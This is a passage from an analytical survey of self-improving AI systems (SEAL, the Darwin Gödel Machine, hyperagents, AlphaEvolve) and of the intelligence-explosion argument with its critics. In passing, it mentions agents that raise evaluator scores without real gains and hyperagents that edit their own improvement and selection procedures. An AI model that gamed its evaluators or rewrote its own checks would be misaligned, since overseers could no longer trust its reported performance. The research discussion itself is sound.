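In all these systems, people decide how training turns answers into new weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system that gives the model some influence over that step. The model writes a "self-edit", which contains text to train on or training settings, such as how strongly each example changes the weights.

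SEAL has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a model with weights θ reads a passage and writes a self-edit SE, usually a list of things that follow from the passage. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the self-edit produces new weights, θ′ = SFT(θ, SE), and the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. In the outer loop, the researchers compare several self-edits for each passage, keep the one that led to the best answers, and train the model to write more like it, so the model gets better over time at writing self-edits it can learn from.

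Zweiger and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, which answered 32.7 per cent of the questions correctly without training on the passages. Training on the raw text hardly helped (33.5 per cent). Self-edits from the untrained model raised the score to 39.7 per cent, and two rounds of the outer loop raised it to 47.0, after which further rounds added little. Training text written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, gave 46.3 per cent. That difference is about seven of the 974 questions, so it is best treated as a tie. When the model was trained on 200 passages at once, SEAL had a clearer lead, at 43.8 to 39.4 per cent.

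A second test used visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark. Here the self-edit was the model's choice from a menu of ready-made ways to vary the examples and set up the training. After the outer loop, 72.5 per cent of self-edits led to a correct solution, up from 20 per cent. But there were only eight test puzzles, and the researchers had picked ones that the small model could solve with the right settings. With settings designed by people, the model solved all eight.

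SEAL's biggest problem is forgetting. As the model learned one passage after another, its performance on the earlier ones gradually declined. This would be a serious obstacle for any system meant to accumulate improvements over months. The method is also slow, because scoring a self-edit means fine-tuning and testing a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. One round with 50 passages required 750 such trials and about six hours on two high-end chips. Each passage also has to come with questions and reference answers, although Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write these itself.

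SEAL is recursive in a modest sense, since the changes it keeps affect how it produces the next ones. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that rebuilds the scaffold. SEAL limits self-edits to training data and settings, which a fixed procedure then applies.

### New ability or greater reliability

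A model that scores higher after training on its own answers may have learned to do something new. Or it may have become more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. To tell the two apart, researchers give the model many attempts at each problem. If p is the probability of solving a problem in one attempt, the probability of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

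Reinforcement learning can raise a model's success rate with one attempt per problem while lowering it with many. For example, a base model might solve one problem with probability 0.05 and another with probability 0.01. Its average success rate is then 3 per cent with one attempt at each problem and about 96 per cent with 256. If reinforcement learning raises the first probability to 0.8 and lowers the second to 0, the averages become 40 per cent and 50 per cent.

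*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found this pattern across several model families and in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both were given many attempts. The base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. Distillation, however, could add new ones from the teacher model.

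One reason to expect this result is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen a solution that the model has already produced at least once. In the R-Zero example, if all five attempts had failed, every reward would have been 0, so every advantage would also have been 0 and the model would have learned nothing from that problem. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites other supporting evidence. In some studies, rewards unrelated to whether an answer was right still produced much of the usual gain. In a count on two mathematics benchmarks, with up to 1,024 attempts, between 0 and 1 per cent of problems were ones that only the trained model could solve.

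Defenders of reinforcement learning reply that many of these experiments were too short. *What Outcome RL Buys* acknowledges a 2025 result by Liu and colleagues in which prolonged training expanded the range of problems the model could solve. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarises the argument that a model given unfamiliar tasks and enough time can discover solutions that were not in its repertoire and then reinforce them.

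*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how training could give a model what is in practice a new ability, even if it only improves skills the model already has. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so it will almost certainly fail a test that allows 1,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 0.9, the model solves the whole problem 12 per cent of the time.

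This argument suggests that the order of the problems matters. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable sequence can take a model past the limits of its base version, and tests this with full pass@k curves. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) cites a controlled experiment in which training worked best at the "edge of competence", on problems that were neither already solved nor impossible. The reward rules in Absolute Zero and R-Zero target problems of roughly this difficulty.

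The dispute was still open in October 2026. *What Outcome RL Buys* split the one-attempt gain into exact components and concluded that it comes mostly from finishing answers and solving problems more reliably, and "rarely" from solving new ones. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) intervened in a base model's work on hard competition problems and attributed the improvement to a few decisions that the base model would not make by itself.

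Both sides could be right about different experiments, because training on problems that a model can already solve mostly makes it more reliable, while training on slightly harder problems may expand the range it can solve. For self-evolving systems, the question is whether that range keeps growing from one round to the next. The main benchmark results for Absolute Zero and R-Zero don't show whether it does, because they measure success in a single attempt rather than in many.

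## Systems that rewrite their own code, tools and strategies

An agent can also improve by rewriting its scaffold instead of its weights. Since the scaffold is ordinary code and text, an agent that can fix other people's software already has much of the skill it needs to edit its own. Editing also takes far less compute than training, and people can read the result, but the main difficulty is deciding which edits to keep.

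### Proving that an edit will help

The strictest rule comes from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*. A Gödel machine starts with a program p, one part of which works on the machine's task while another searches for proofs. The program also contains axioms, which are formal statements about the hardware, the environment, the program itself and what counts as success. Success, or utility, is the expected total of all future rewards:

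u(s, Env) = E_μ[ Σ r(τ) | s, Env ], with τ running from the present to T

Here s is the machine's internal state, Env is the state of its environment, r(τ) is the reward at time τ, T is the end of the machine's life, and μ is the probability distribution over the environment's possible responses.

The proof searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that making it now gives higher utility than leaving p as it is. When it finds both, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of p, including the proof searcher. Leaving p as it is includes the option of searching longer for a better rewrite, so the proof must show that rewriting now is better than continuing to search. Schmidhuber concludes that every such rewrite is globally optimal, given the axioms and the available resources.

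The logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine must therefore ignore some useful rewrites because no proof of their usefulness exists. It must also ignore others because the proof would take too long to find. Schmidhuber replies that without a proof "humans cannot do much either", but people often adopt useful changes by trying them out, without proof.

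To prove that a new search command will help a bug-fixing agent built on a language model, one would need axioms that formally describe how billions of weights will respond to the command's output and which bugs users will report. Nobody can write such axioms. Even informed guesses about what will help often fail. Yang and colleagues, for example, found that a search tool modelled on human editors made their agent worse.

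### Testing instead of proving

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a benchmark. Their system, the DGM, starts with one simple coding agent that has a command line and a file editor. The agent runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights never change. Each iteration produces one new agent, in four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. A high score raises an agent's chances, and having many working children lowers them.
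2. The parent examines the logs of its own benchmark runs and proposes a feature to add.
3. The parent receives this proposal as a coding task and implements it in a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The system tests the child on benchmark tasks. If the child runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive with its score.

In a simplified version of the first step, an agent's weight in the draw is its score divided by one plus its number of children. An agent that scores 40 per cent and has three children gets a weight of 0.1. An agent that scores 30 per cent and has no children gets 0.3, so it is three times as likely to become the next parent.

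A child agent can enter the archive even if it scores worse than its parent. The line that led to the best agent on SWE-bench included two such children, so a system that kept only improvements would have abandoned that line.

After 80 iterations, the score on SWE-bench rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of coding tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The gap between 38 and 30.7 is probably due in part to luck, since picking the top scorer among dozens of agents on 50 tasks favours one that happened to do well on them. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and incurred "significant API costs" (charges for using the model), according to Zhang, Hu and colleagues.

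Most of the changes were sensible engineering. The original editor could only display or replace whole files, while later versions could display selected lines and replace particular pieces of text. Later agents also attempted a task several times and had a model choose the best attempt. The changes also helped with a different model. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the original agent solved 23 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 33 per cent. The best commercial agents of the time, which teams of experts had designed by hand, still scored higher.

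Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tested two versions of the system, each with one component removed. In the version without the archive, each new agent replaced the last, so a bad edit made later improvements harder. In the other version, the original agent made all the edits, however good its successors became, and scores rose at first but soon levelled off. Both versions ended with lower scores than the full system.

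The comparison with a fixed editor matters more for the superintelligence argument because it bears on whether the agent became better at producing improved successors or only at solving tasks, such as fixing bugs in other people's code. The DGM relies on these two abilities improving together, on the grounds that editing one's own code is a coding task. The result supports this, since the evolved agents evidently made more useful edits than the original one could. But the evidence is indirect, because it comes from comparing the outcomes of whole runs and not the editors themselves.

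### Judging an agent by its descendants

If good task-solvers were always good improvers, a high score would be a reliable sign of a promising parent. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that it is a rather weak one. Their system, the HGM, judges an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. They define clade-metaproductivity (CMP) as the expected score of the best agent that a clade will contain at the end of the search. The HGM estimates it from the tests run so far:

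estimated CMP = tests passed by the clade / all tests taken by the clade

Suppose agent A passed 6 of 10 tests, but its descendants passed only 9 of 30. Its estimated CMP is 15/40, or 0.375. Agent B passed 4 of 10, and its descendants passed 18 of 30, so its estimated CMP is 22/40, or 0.55. The HGM would usually choose B as the next parent, although A itself scored higher. The choice is partly random so that clades with few tests are sometimes chosen, and it becomes less random as the budget runs out.

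The HGM also separates editing from testing. The DGM tests each new agent on a whole batch of tasks, even if it fails the early ones. The HGM decides after each test whether to create another agent or continue testing an existing one.

Wang and colleagues compared the HGM with the DGM and with SICA, an earlier self-editing agent. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), SICA always has its best-scoring version make the next edit. For each method, they measured the correlation between the number used to pick a parent and the best score its descendants reached. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.29 for the DGM, 0.44 for SICA and 0.78 for the HGM, where 1 is a perfect correlation. These figures were weighted towards agents that had been tested more. Without the weighting, the HGM's lead was much smaller, at 0.51 against 0.41 for the DGM and 0.44 for SICA.

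All three methods started from an agent that solved 24 of the 60 tasks, and had a budget of 800 individual tests. The HGM's best agent solved 34, the DGM's 32 and SICA's 30, although SICA ran into repeated errors partway through. A difference of two tasks could easily be chance. The saving in computing is less likely to be, since the HGM used 517 processor-hours and the DGM 1,231.

In a longer run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the benchmark, the HGM raised the success rate of an agent based on GPT-5 mini from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. On 207 tasks from outside that set, the evolved agent scored 40.1 per cent and the starting agent 34.8 per cent. SWE-agent, the human-designed scaffold from the Diophantine example, scored 39.6 per cent with the same model, solving one task fewer than the evolved agent.

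Wang and colleagues also prove that a system that knew every agent's true CMP could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The result assumes that proofs use none of the budget, every edit uses the same amount, tests are repeatable and only the final agent's score matters. The HGM only estimates CMP, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. CMP also doesn't isolate an agent's skill at making improvements. Descendants inherit their ancestor's code, so a clade may do well because the ancestor had a good file editor, even if that ancestor was poor at designing new features.

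### Making the improver editable

Both the DGM and the HGM depend on the overlap between coding and self-editing. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not necessarily get better at changing its own code. The DGM also uses a handwritten procedure, which no agent can edit, to turn test results into an instruction about what to improve next.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which works on the tasks, and a meta agent, which can edit the whole program, including its own code. The system keeps the DGM's archive and starts with very simple versions of both agents.

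On Polyglot, the hyperagents improved from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, about as much as the DGM had. The same method also worked outside coding. In one task, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and accuracy on unseen papers rose from 0 to 71 per cent. In another, it wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot, and the score rose from 0.06 to 0.37. The original DGM usually scored zero on both. When the researchers rewrote its instruction procedure by hand for these tasks, it reached 59 per cent and 0.35. The hyperagents scored higher without this customisation, but the differences were not statistically significant.

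Some edits changed the improvement process itself. The meta agents added code to track scores across generations and a memory to store their conclusions. One saved note described generation 55 as the most accurate reviewer but too harsh and generation 64 as better balanced, and included a plan to combine the two.

To find out whether the meta agents had become better improvers, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues moved them to a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. They froze each meta agent and let it produce up to 50 generations of task agents. The measure, "improvement@50", is the test score of the best task agent found minus that of the one it started with. They also transferred the two parts of the hyperagent separately:

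| Meta agent (the improver) | Starting task agent | Median gain in test score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.00 |
| Original | Evolved on other tasks | 0.10 |
| Evolved on other tasks | Original | 0.62 |
| Evolved on other tasks | Evolved on other tasks | 0.63 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the evolved meta agent, which had never worked on mathematics. This is much more direct evidence than the DGM provided that the improver itself had become better. In the same test, agents from the hand-customised DGM had a median gain of zero.

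However, the original task agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, though the underlying model may have been able to grade quite well. A meta agent that had learned to check formats could then produce a large gain by fixing that one error, and the measure doesn't distinguish such a fix from deeper improvements.

The advantage also shrank with time. When the meta agents could keep editing themselves for 200 iterations, the evolved hyperagents reached a median score of 0.64 and the original ones 0.61, which was not a significant difference with five runs each. If better improvers kept producing still better improvers, we would expect the early lead to grow. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the scores may have been close to a ceiling, but acknowledge that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

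Other systems edit a narrower part of the scaffold. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a software problem. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* summarises Dream-RSI, which changes its strategy. It simulates new searches from records of past discoveries and uses those simulations to improve its rules for exploring, without changing the coding agent itself.

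### AlphaEvolve and Google's computers

AlphaEvolve mostly improves other programs, but some of them help to train the models it runs on. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the result (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). In each cycle, AlphaEvolve draws earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt with their scores. A Gemini model proposes edits, and AlphaEvolve applies them, scores the new program and stores it. A fast Gemini model supplies many ideas, and a stronger one occasionally supplies better ones. AlphaEvolve runs easy tests first to remove weak candidates, so only promising ones go on to tests that can take 100 hours of computing.

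One target was a kernel, a small program that performs matrix multiplications when Google trains Gemini. The chips split a large multiplication into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule to choose the tile size and scored each candidate by its measured running time. The rule affects only how the chips divide the work, so the answers stay correct. Novikov and colleagues used half of a collection of real matrix shapes for the search and kept the other half for testing. The new rule made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average than the experts' rule, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

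These two figures imply that the kernel accounted for only about 5 per cent of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that.

A second discovery was a short formula for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while its processors are idle, and the formula reduces this waste, recovering an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reported that the formula had already been in use for more than a year. AlphaEvolve also made a kernel for running a finished model 32 per cent faster and removed unnecessary bits from a chip circuit, though other design software independently found the same simplification.

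According to Google DeepMind's May 2026 update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the company now regularly uses the system to help design its AI chips, and the next generation includes a circuit the system proposed. AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for managing a cache, a small store of frequently used data, while earlier work had taken people months. It also reduced unnecessary data writes in Google's Spanner database by 20 per cent. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), in a post they later updated, say its general release to cloud customers was in July 2026. The May update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time.

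### What a one per cent saving can do

Gemini helped to speed up Gemini's training, so this is a real feedback loop, but a very weak one. Suppose Google spends all the saved time on training the next model for longer. That model gets 1/0.99, or about 1.01, times as much training. Suppose also, generously, that 1 per cent more training makes a model's later savings 1 per cent larger. The first saving then adds 1 per cent of 1 per cent to the next one, and so on:

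1% + 0.01% + 0.0001% + … = 1% / (1 − 0.01) ≈ 1.01%

All the later rounds together add about a hundredth of a percentage point. For larger gains, AlphaEvolve would have to find new savings each time. If every generation of Gemini cut training time by another 1 per cent, training would be about 10 per cent shorter after ten generations and would take 69 generations to halve. This assumes that savings don't get harder to find.

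The saving in engineers' time could matter more. Novikov and colleagues report that optimising the kernel took days instead of several months (or weeks, according to the announcement). If this holds for many components, the same staff could attempt far more improvements. But people still have to define the problems. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts worked over many months to discover which goals and constraints led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

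### What the systems cannot change

None of these systems changes everything that determines its progress:

| System | What it can change | What stays fixed | Did it become a better improver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | The agent's code, prompts and tools | Model, benchmark, archive rules, instruction procedure | Probably, on indirect evidence from coding |
| HGM | The agent's code, prompts and tools | Model, benchmark, search rules | Not measured separately from coding scores |
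| Hyperagents | All of the above, plus the improvement procedure | Model, tasks, evaluation, and choice of parent in the main experiments | Yes on a new task, but without a clear lasting lead |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs that users choose, and some of its own prompts | Models during a run, scoring function, search rules | Not shown for the training saving |

Because the evaluator is fixed, all four systems are doing bounded self-refinement in Chen and colleagues' sense, though they may still find ways to raise their scores without getting better at the task. The outer loop, which selects the agents that become parents, is easier to make editable than the evaluator. In preliminary experiments by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, hyperagents edit the selection rule.

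The fixed model is probably the most serious restriction. A scaffold can help a model use its abilities, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the DGM is still limited by its underlying model. They suggest that a future version could rewrite its own training script and produce a new model, which would take far more computing. For now, a better model has to come from elsewhere. The self-written scaffold did make Anthropic's newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, much more useful. When it replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the evolved agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 50 to 59.5 per cent, while the original agent's hardly changed, going from 20 to 19 per cent.

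## The argument from self-improvement to superintelligence

Most of today's self-evolving systems improve for a while and then level off. The belief that they could lead to superintelligence therefore rests less on their results than on an argument, made decades before these systems existed, about what happens once AI becomes good at designing AI.

### From Good to Chalmers

Good published it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In numbered steps, it runs:

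1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) explains how the argument reaches its last step. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it is one of the machines that people can design. It can design a better machine than any of those, so it can design one better than itself.

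Good's argument has two gaps. He starts with a machine that already meets most definitions of superintelligence and doesn't explain how anyone would build one. He also doesn't specify how much better each machine is than the last, and a series of ever smaller improvements might add little in total.

Chalmers starts lower. In this version, "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than any human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument is then:

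1. Barring defeaters, people will build AI before long.
2. Barring defeaters, AI will lead to AI+ soon after.
3. Barring defeaters, AI+ will lead to AI++ soon after.
4. So, barring defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a ban on the research.

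For premise 1, Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to produce it faster. Premise 2 depends on how the first AI is built. If engineers copied a human brain neuron by neuron, making the copy more exact would not make it more intelligent. But if they used machine learning, they could improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Today's language models come from machine learning, so this part of the argument has held up well.

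Premise 3 relies on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose the first AI+ is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers. It can then build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 49 such steps, the latest machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as the original designers, and Chalmers suggests 100 times as a possible threshold for superintelligence. The thesis only has to hold for that many generations for the argument to reach this threshold.

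As evidence, Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person. He argues that their design abilities differed by a relatively small amount, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Chalmers concedes that returns might diminish, so that a 10 per cent increase leads to a 5 per cent increase, then 2.5 per cent, and so on.

### What self-evolving agents add

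The self-improvement loop need not start at human level. Chalmers notes that a much less intelligent system could start it if that system could improve itself or design better systems. He mentions Schmidhuber's Gödel machine as a theoretical example, one of the few available at the time.

Gao and colleagues describe a path from language models to agents, then to self-evolving agents, and finally to a "hypothetical" artificial superintelligence. Engineers control less of the learning along this path. They choose the data and schedule the updates for an ordinary model, while a self-evolving agent increasingly learns from its own experience.

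This adds some mechanisms to Chalmers's argument but doesn't supply the missing reasoning. Gao and colleagues present the last step as the direction in which development is heading and leave open what comes after self-evolving agents. They also set a lower bar for superintelligence than Bostrom does, which makes that step look shorter.

### Five premises

The modern argument needs five premises. Each could fail even if the others were true.

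| Premise | Section that tests it |
|---|---|
| 1. AI can do the work of improving AI. | What measurements show about AI speeding up AI research |
| 2. A better system is a better improver. | What measurements show about AI speeding up AI research |
| 3. Improvements do not become harder faster than the improver gets better. | Whether compute and diminishing returns stop the loop |
| 4. Gains on checkable tasks carry over to general ability. | Whether the evaluator sets a ceiling; Whether compute and diminishing returns stop the loop |
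| 5. No outside input halts the loop first. | Whether the evaluator sets a ceiling; Whether a system can learn without new information from outside; Whether compute and diminishing returns stop the loop |

Premise 1 already has a good deal of support. Clark (2026) says in *Automating AI Research* that AI can now automate "a major component of AI R&D", including writing and checking code. Anthropic argues that big ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from incremental work of the kind Claude does well, in which researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again.

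Anthropic's best example is an April 2026 project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

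At OpenAI, people also still set the priorities. According to Fortune (2026), a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed there. Premise 1 is therefore true of much of the work, but not yet all of it.

Premise 2 goes back to Good's observation that designing machines is intellectual work. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), the physicist Anthony Aguirre adds that progress speeds up as AI does more of the work, because AI operates much faster than people. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* points out that AI companies are short of talent and that even the best researchers need sleep. Willison (2026) quotes a passage, apparently from Anthropic, about "compute multipliers", improvements that get more out of the same computing power. The passage predicts that Claude will find them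 entirely by itself, so their number will "grow faster and faster".

Chalmers distinguishes working faster from designing better, but the two would be very powerful together. Suppose a machine needs two years of its own working time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. Each generation would then take half as long to build as the one before, so without physical limits the result would be an intelligence explosion in the strict sense.

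The computer scientist John Thickstun takes a more sober view in the same Fortune article. For years, people have used each generation of models to help write the code for the next, and experiments in which models train other models have produced minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Among the self-editing systems, the hyperagents provided the most direct evidence for premise 2, but their early lead shrank as the runs went on.

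### When better improvers are not enough

Supporters of premise 3 expect greater intelligence to open up new improvements at least as fast as it uses up the old ones. Chalmers thinks that a 10 per cent increase in the relevant abilities would probably lead to "all sorts of intellectual breakthroughs" and so to a larger increase in the next generation. Bostrom, as Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, summarises the argument, uses a ratio:

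rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. A self-improving AI adds to the effort, so progress accelerates as long as recalcitrance stays low. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months, reaches 1,000 times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

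Some economists think growth could become explosive even with diminishing returns. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* describes a model by Erdil and Besiroglu in which this happens as long as the returns to producing ideas diminish slowly enough, but objects that the result requires "a few mammoth assumptions".

The argument depends heavily on premise 3, as a simple example shows. Suppose the gain in each generation is 10 per cent multiplied by the system's ability and divided by the difficulty of the next improvement, with ability and difficulty both starting at 1. Premise 2 is then always true, because a better system gains more at any given level of difficulty.

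| Difficulty of the next improvement | First three gains | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 10%, 11%, 12.2% | More than 100 times the starting ability after 14 generations |
| Rises as fast as ability | 10%, 10%, 10% | More than 100 times the starting ability after 49 generations |
| Doubles every generation | 10%, 5.5%, 2.9% | Never more than about 23 per cent above the starting ability |

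In the last row, every system is a better improver than the one that built it, but self-improvement still stalls. The conclusion therefore fails if premise 2 holds and premise 3 does not. Evidence that AI is getting better at AI research can't settle whether the conclusion holds without evidence on how quickly that research gets harder.

### From programming to everything else

Even a long-running self-improvement loop might produce only a superhuman programmer, because self-training works best where computers can check the answers. Premise 4 is that the gains spread to abilities that are harder to check.

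Chalmers offers a defence. Let G be an ability that improves itself, such as programming, and let H be an ability we care about, such as scientific reasoning. A system with a great deal of G but little H may still be able to build a system that has H, if it is good enough at building systems. Gains in G therefore only need to bring the ability to *create* good scientists, diplomats or poets. This makes premise 4 easier to satisfy, though a system that sets out to build a good diplomat still needs some way to recognise one.

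Anthropic's defence is more empirical. AI models were once unable to explain why a joke was funny but later became good at it, and their research judgment might improve in the same way. To test this, Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen a poor next step, and asked models what they would do at that point. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, compared the suggestions with the researcher's choices. It preferred the model's suggestion 51 per cent of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64 per cent for the best model of April 2026. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The improvement is evidence for premise 4, but the test favours the models because it uses moments when the researcher chose badly, and the judge is also a model.

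Salvaggio objects that a model can get much better at checkable tasks without gaining the other abilities it would need to keep improving itself. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues more generally that excellent performance on one type of task doesn't justify assuming broad ability.

The writer and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has changed his view on this considerably. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argued that if a human-like learner were close, the "whole approach of training on verifiable outcomes is doomed". By November 2026, according to Salvaggio, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of months and the best experts in every field by 2030 or earlier.

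### Chips, energy and the decision to stop

The loop also uses things it doesn't produce, such as chips, electricity, experimental results and human judgment. For premise 5 to hold, none of these can run out too early. Chalmers expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+, which could also find new ways to use energy. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, cites internal results as grounds for "a strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement.

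Others expect many small losses to add up. *Monday AI Radar 18* recommends Nathan Lambert's essay "Lossy self-improvement" as the most persuasive case that friction could prevent an intelligence explosion, though it still considers an explosion more likely.

People might also decide to stop. Chalmers considers active prevention or a lack of motivation the most likely reason for the argument to fail. This no longer looks far-fetched, because in September 2026 several AI industry leaders joined a call to slow down.

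### Superintelligence without a runaway loop

Superintelligence may still be possible even if one of the premises is false. In the middle row of the table, ability grows by a steady 10 per cent per generation. Human researchers could in principle produce the same growth without help from AI, and ability would pass the same threshold after the same number of generations.

The game of Go provides a real but narrow example. AlphaGo Zero started from scratch and reached a vastly superhuman level after three days of playing against itself. People had written its learning method, and it didn't redesign that method. Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" for a system that starts a self-improvement loop. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), he says that AlphaGo Zero involved no such loop.

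Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, argue that self-improving AI is dangerous and may take a long time to achieve. They instead propose building AI that is good at doing research with people, from the first idea to the experiment, so that both become more capable.

### Chollet's objection

Yudkowsky was replying to "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", an essay by François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks. Chollet first argues that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He says a human's intelligence is specialized for being human, just as an octopus's is for being an octopus. He also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result showing that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems.

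The theorem is true, but most of the problems it averages over have no pattern at all. Yudkowsky illustrates this with coin flips. If every possible sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, then even after 1,000 heads in a row, the next flip is still 50:50, and no method can do better. In a world with patterns, some methods work much more widely than others. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability of heads as:

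(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Here M is the number of heads so far and N the number of tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails, the estimate is 151/227, or about two thirds. With enough flips, the rule's estimate approaches the bias of any coin, while a rule that always answers 73 per cent works only for coins with that bias. A person is more general still, and would notice a repeating sequence such as heads, tails, tails. Generality therefore comes in degrees, and the theorem gives no reason to think that humans have reached the highest.

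Chollet's second point is that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A clever human who grows up in the jungle "is but a hairless ape", and people with exceptional IQs don't take over the world. He concludes that an AI with a superhuman brain would also need the right body, culture and problems. Yudkowsky replies that all human brains are very similar, so we can learn little from their differences about what a much larger or faster mind could do. AlphaGo Zero also surpassed all human knowledge of Go without human teachers. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a computer can simulate Go perfectly and always determine who won. Science and politics have no such simulator, so Chollet's point is still a reason to doubt premise 5.

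Chollet's third point concerns science, which is a kind of self-improving system because its discoveries provide better tools for making more discoveries. He thinks it has still progressed at a roughly linear rate, with physics advancing about as much from 1900 to 1950 as from 1950 to 2000 even though its resources had grown greatly. Yudkowsky largely accepts this for recent history but blames bureaucracy and the limits of human brains. Each new scientist has to learn everything from the beginning, whereas software can simply be copied.

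Yudkowsky also imagines AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster but have ordinary computers for their experiments, and guesses that progress might speed up 50-fold. The example illustrates the disagreement. If steady progress takes ever more research effort, AI might supply that effort by running more copies of itself, but only while there is enough computing power for the copies and their experiments.

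### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad argues that defenders of an intelligence explosion assume an extraordinary rate of growth, sustained over several orders of magnitude, and offer too little evidence for it. Thorstad doesn't argue that such an explosion is physically impossible. Many things grow explosively only for a while. In 1960, a famous model of population growth predicted an infinite number of people by 2026, but growth has slowed since then.

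One reason to doubt the argument is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving on schedule only because companies spent far more on research. Thorstad compares this to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. A better angler may catch more, but that doesn't make the remaining fish any easier to catch.

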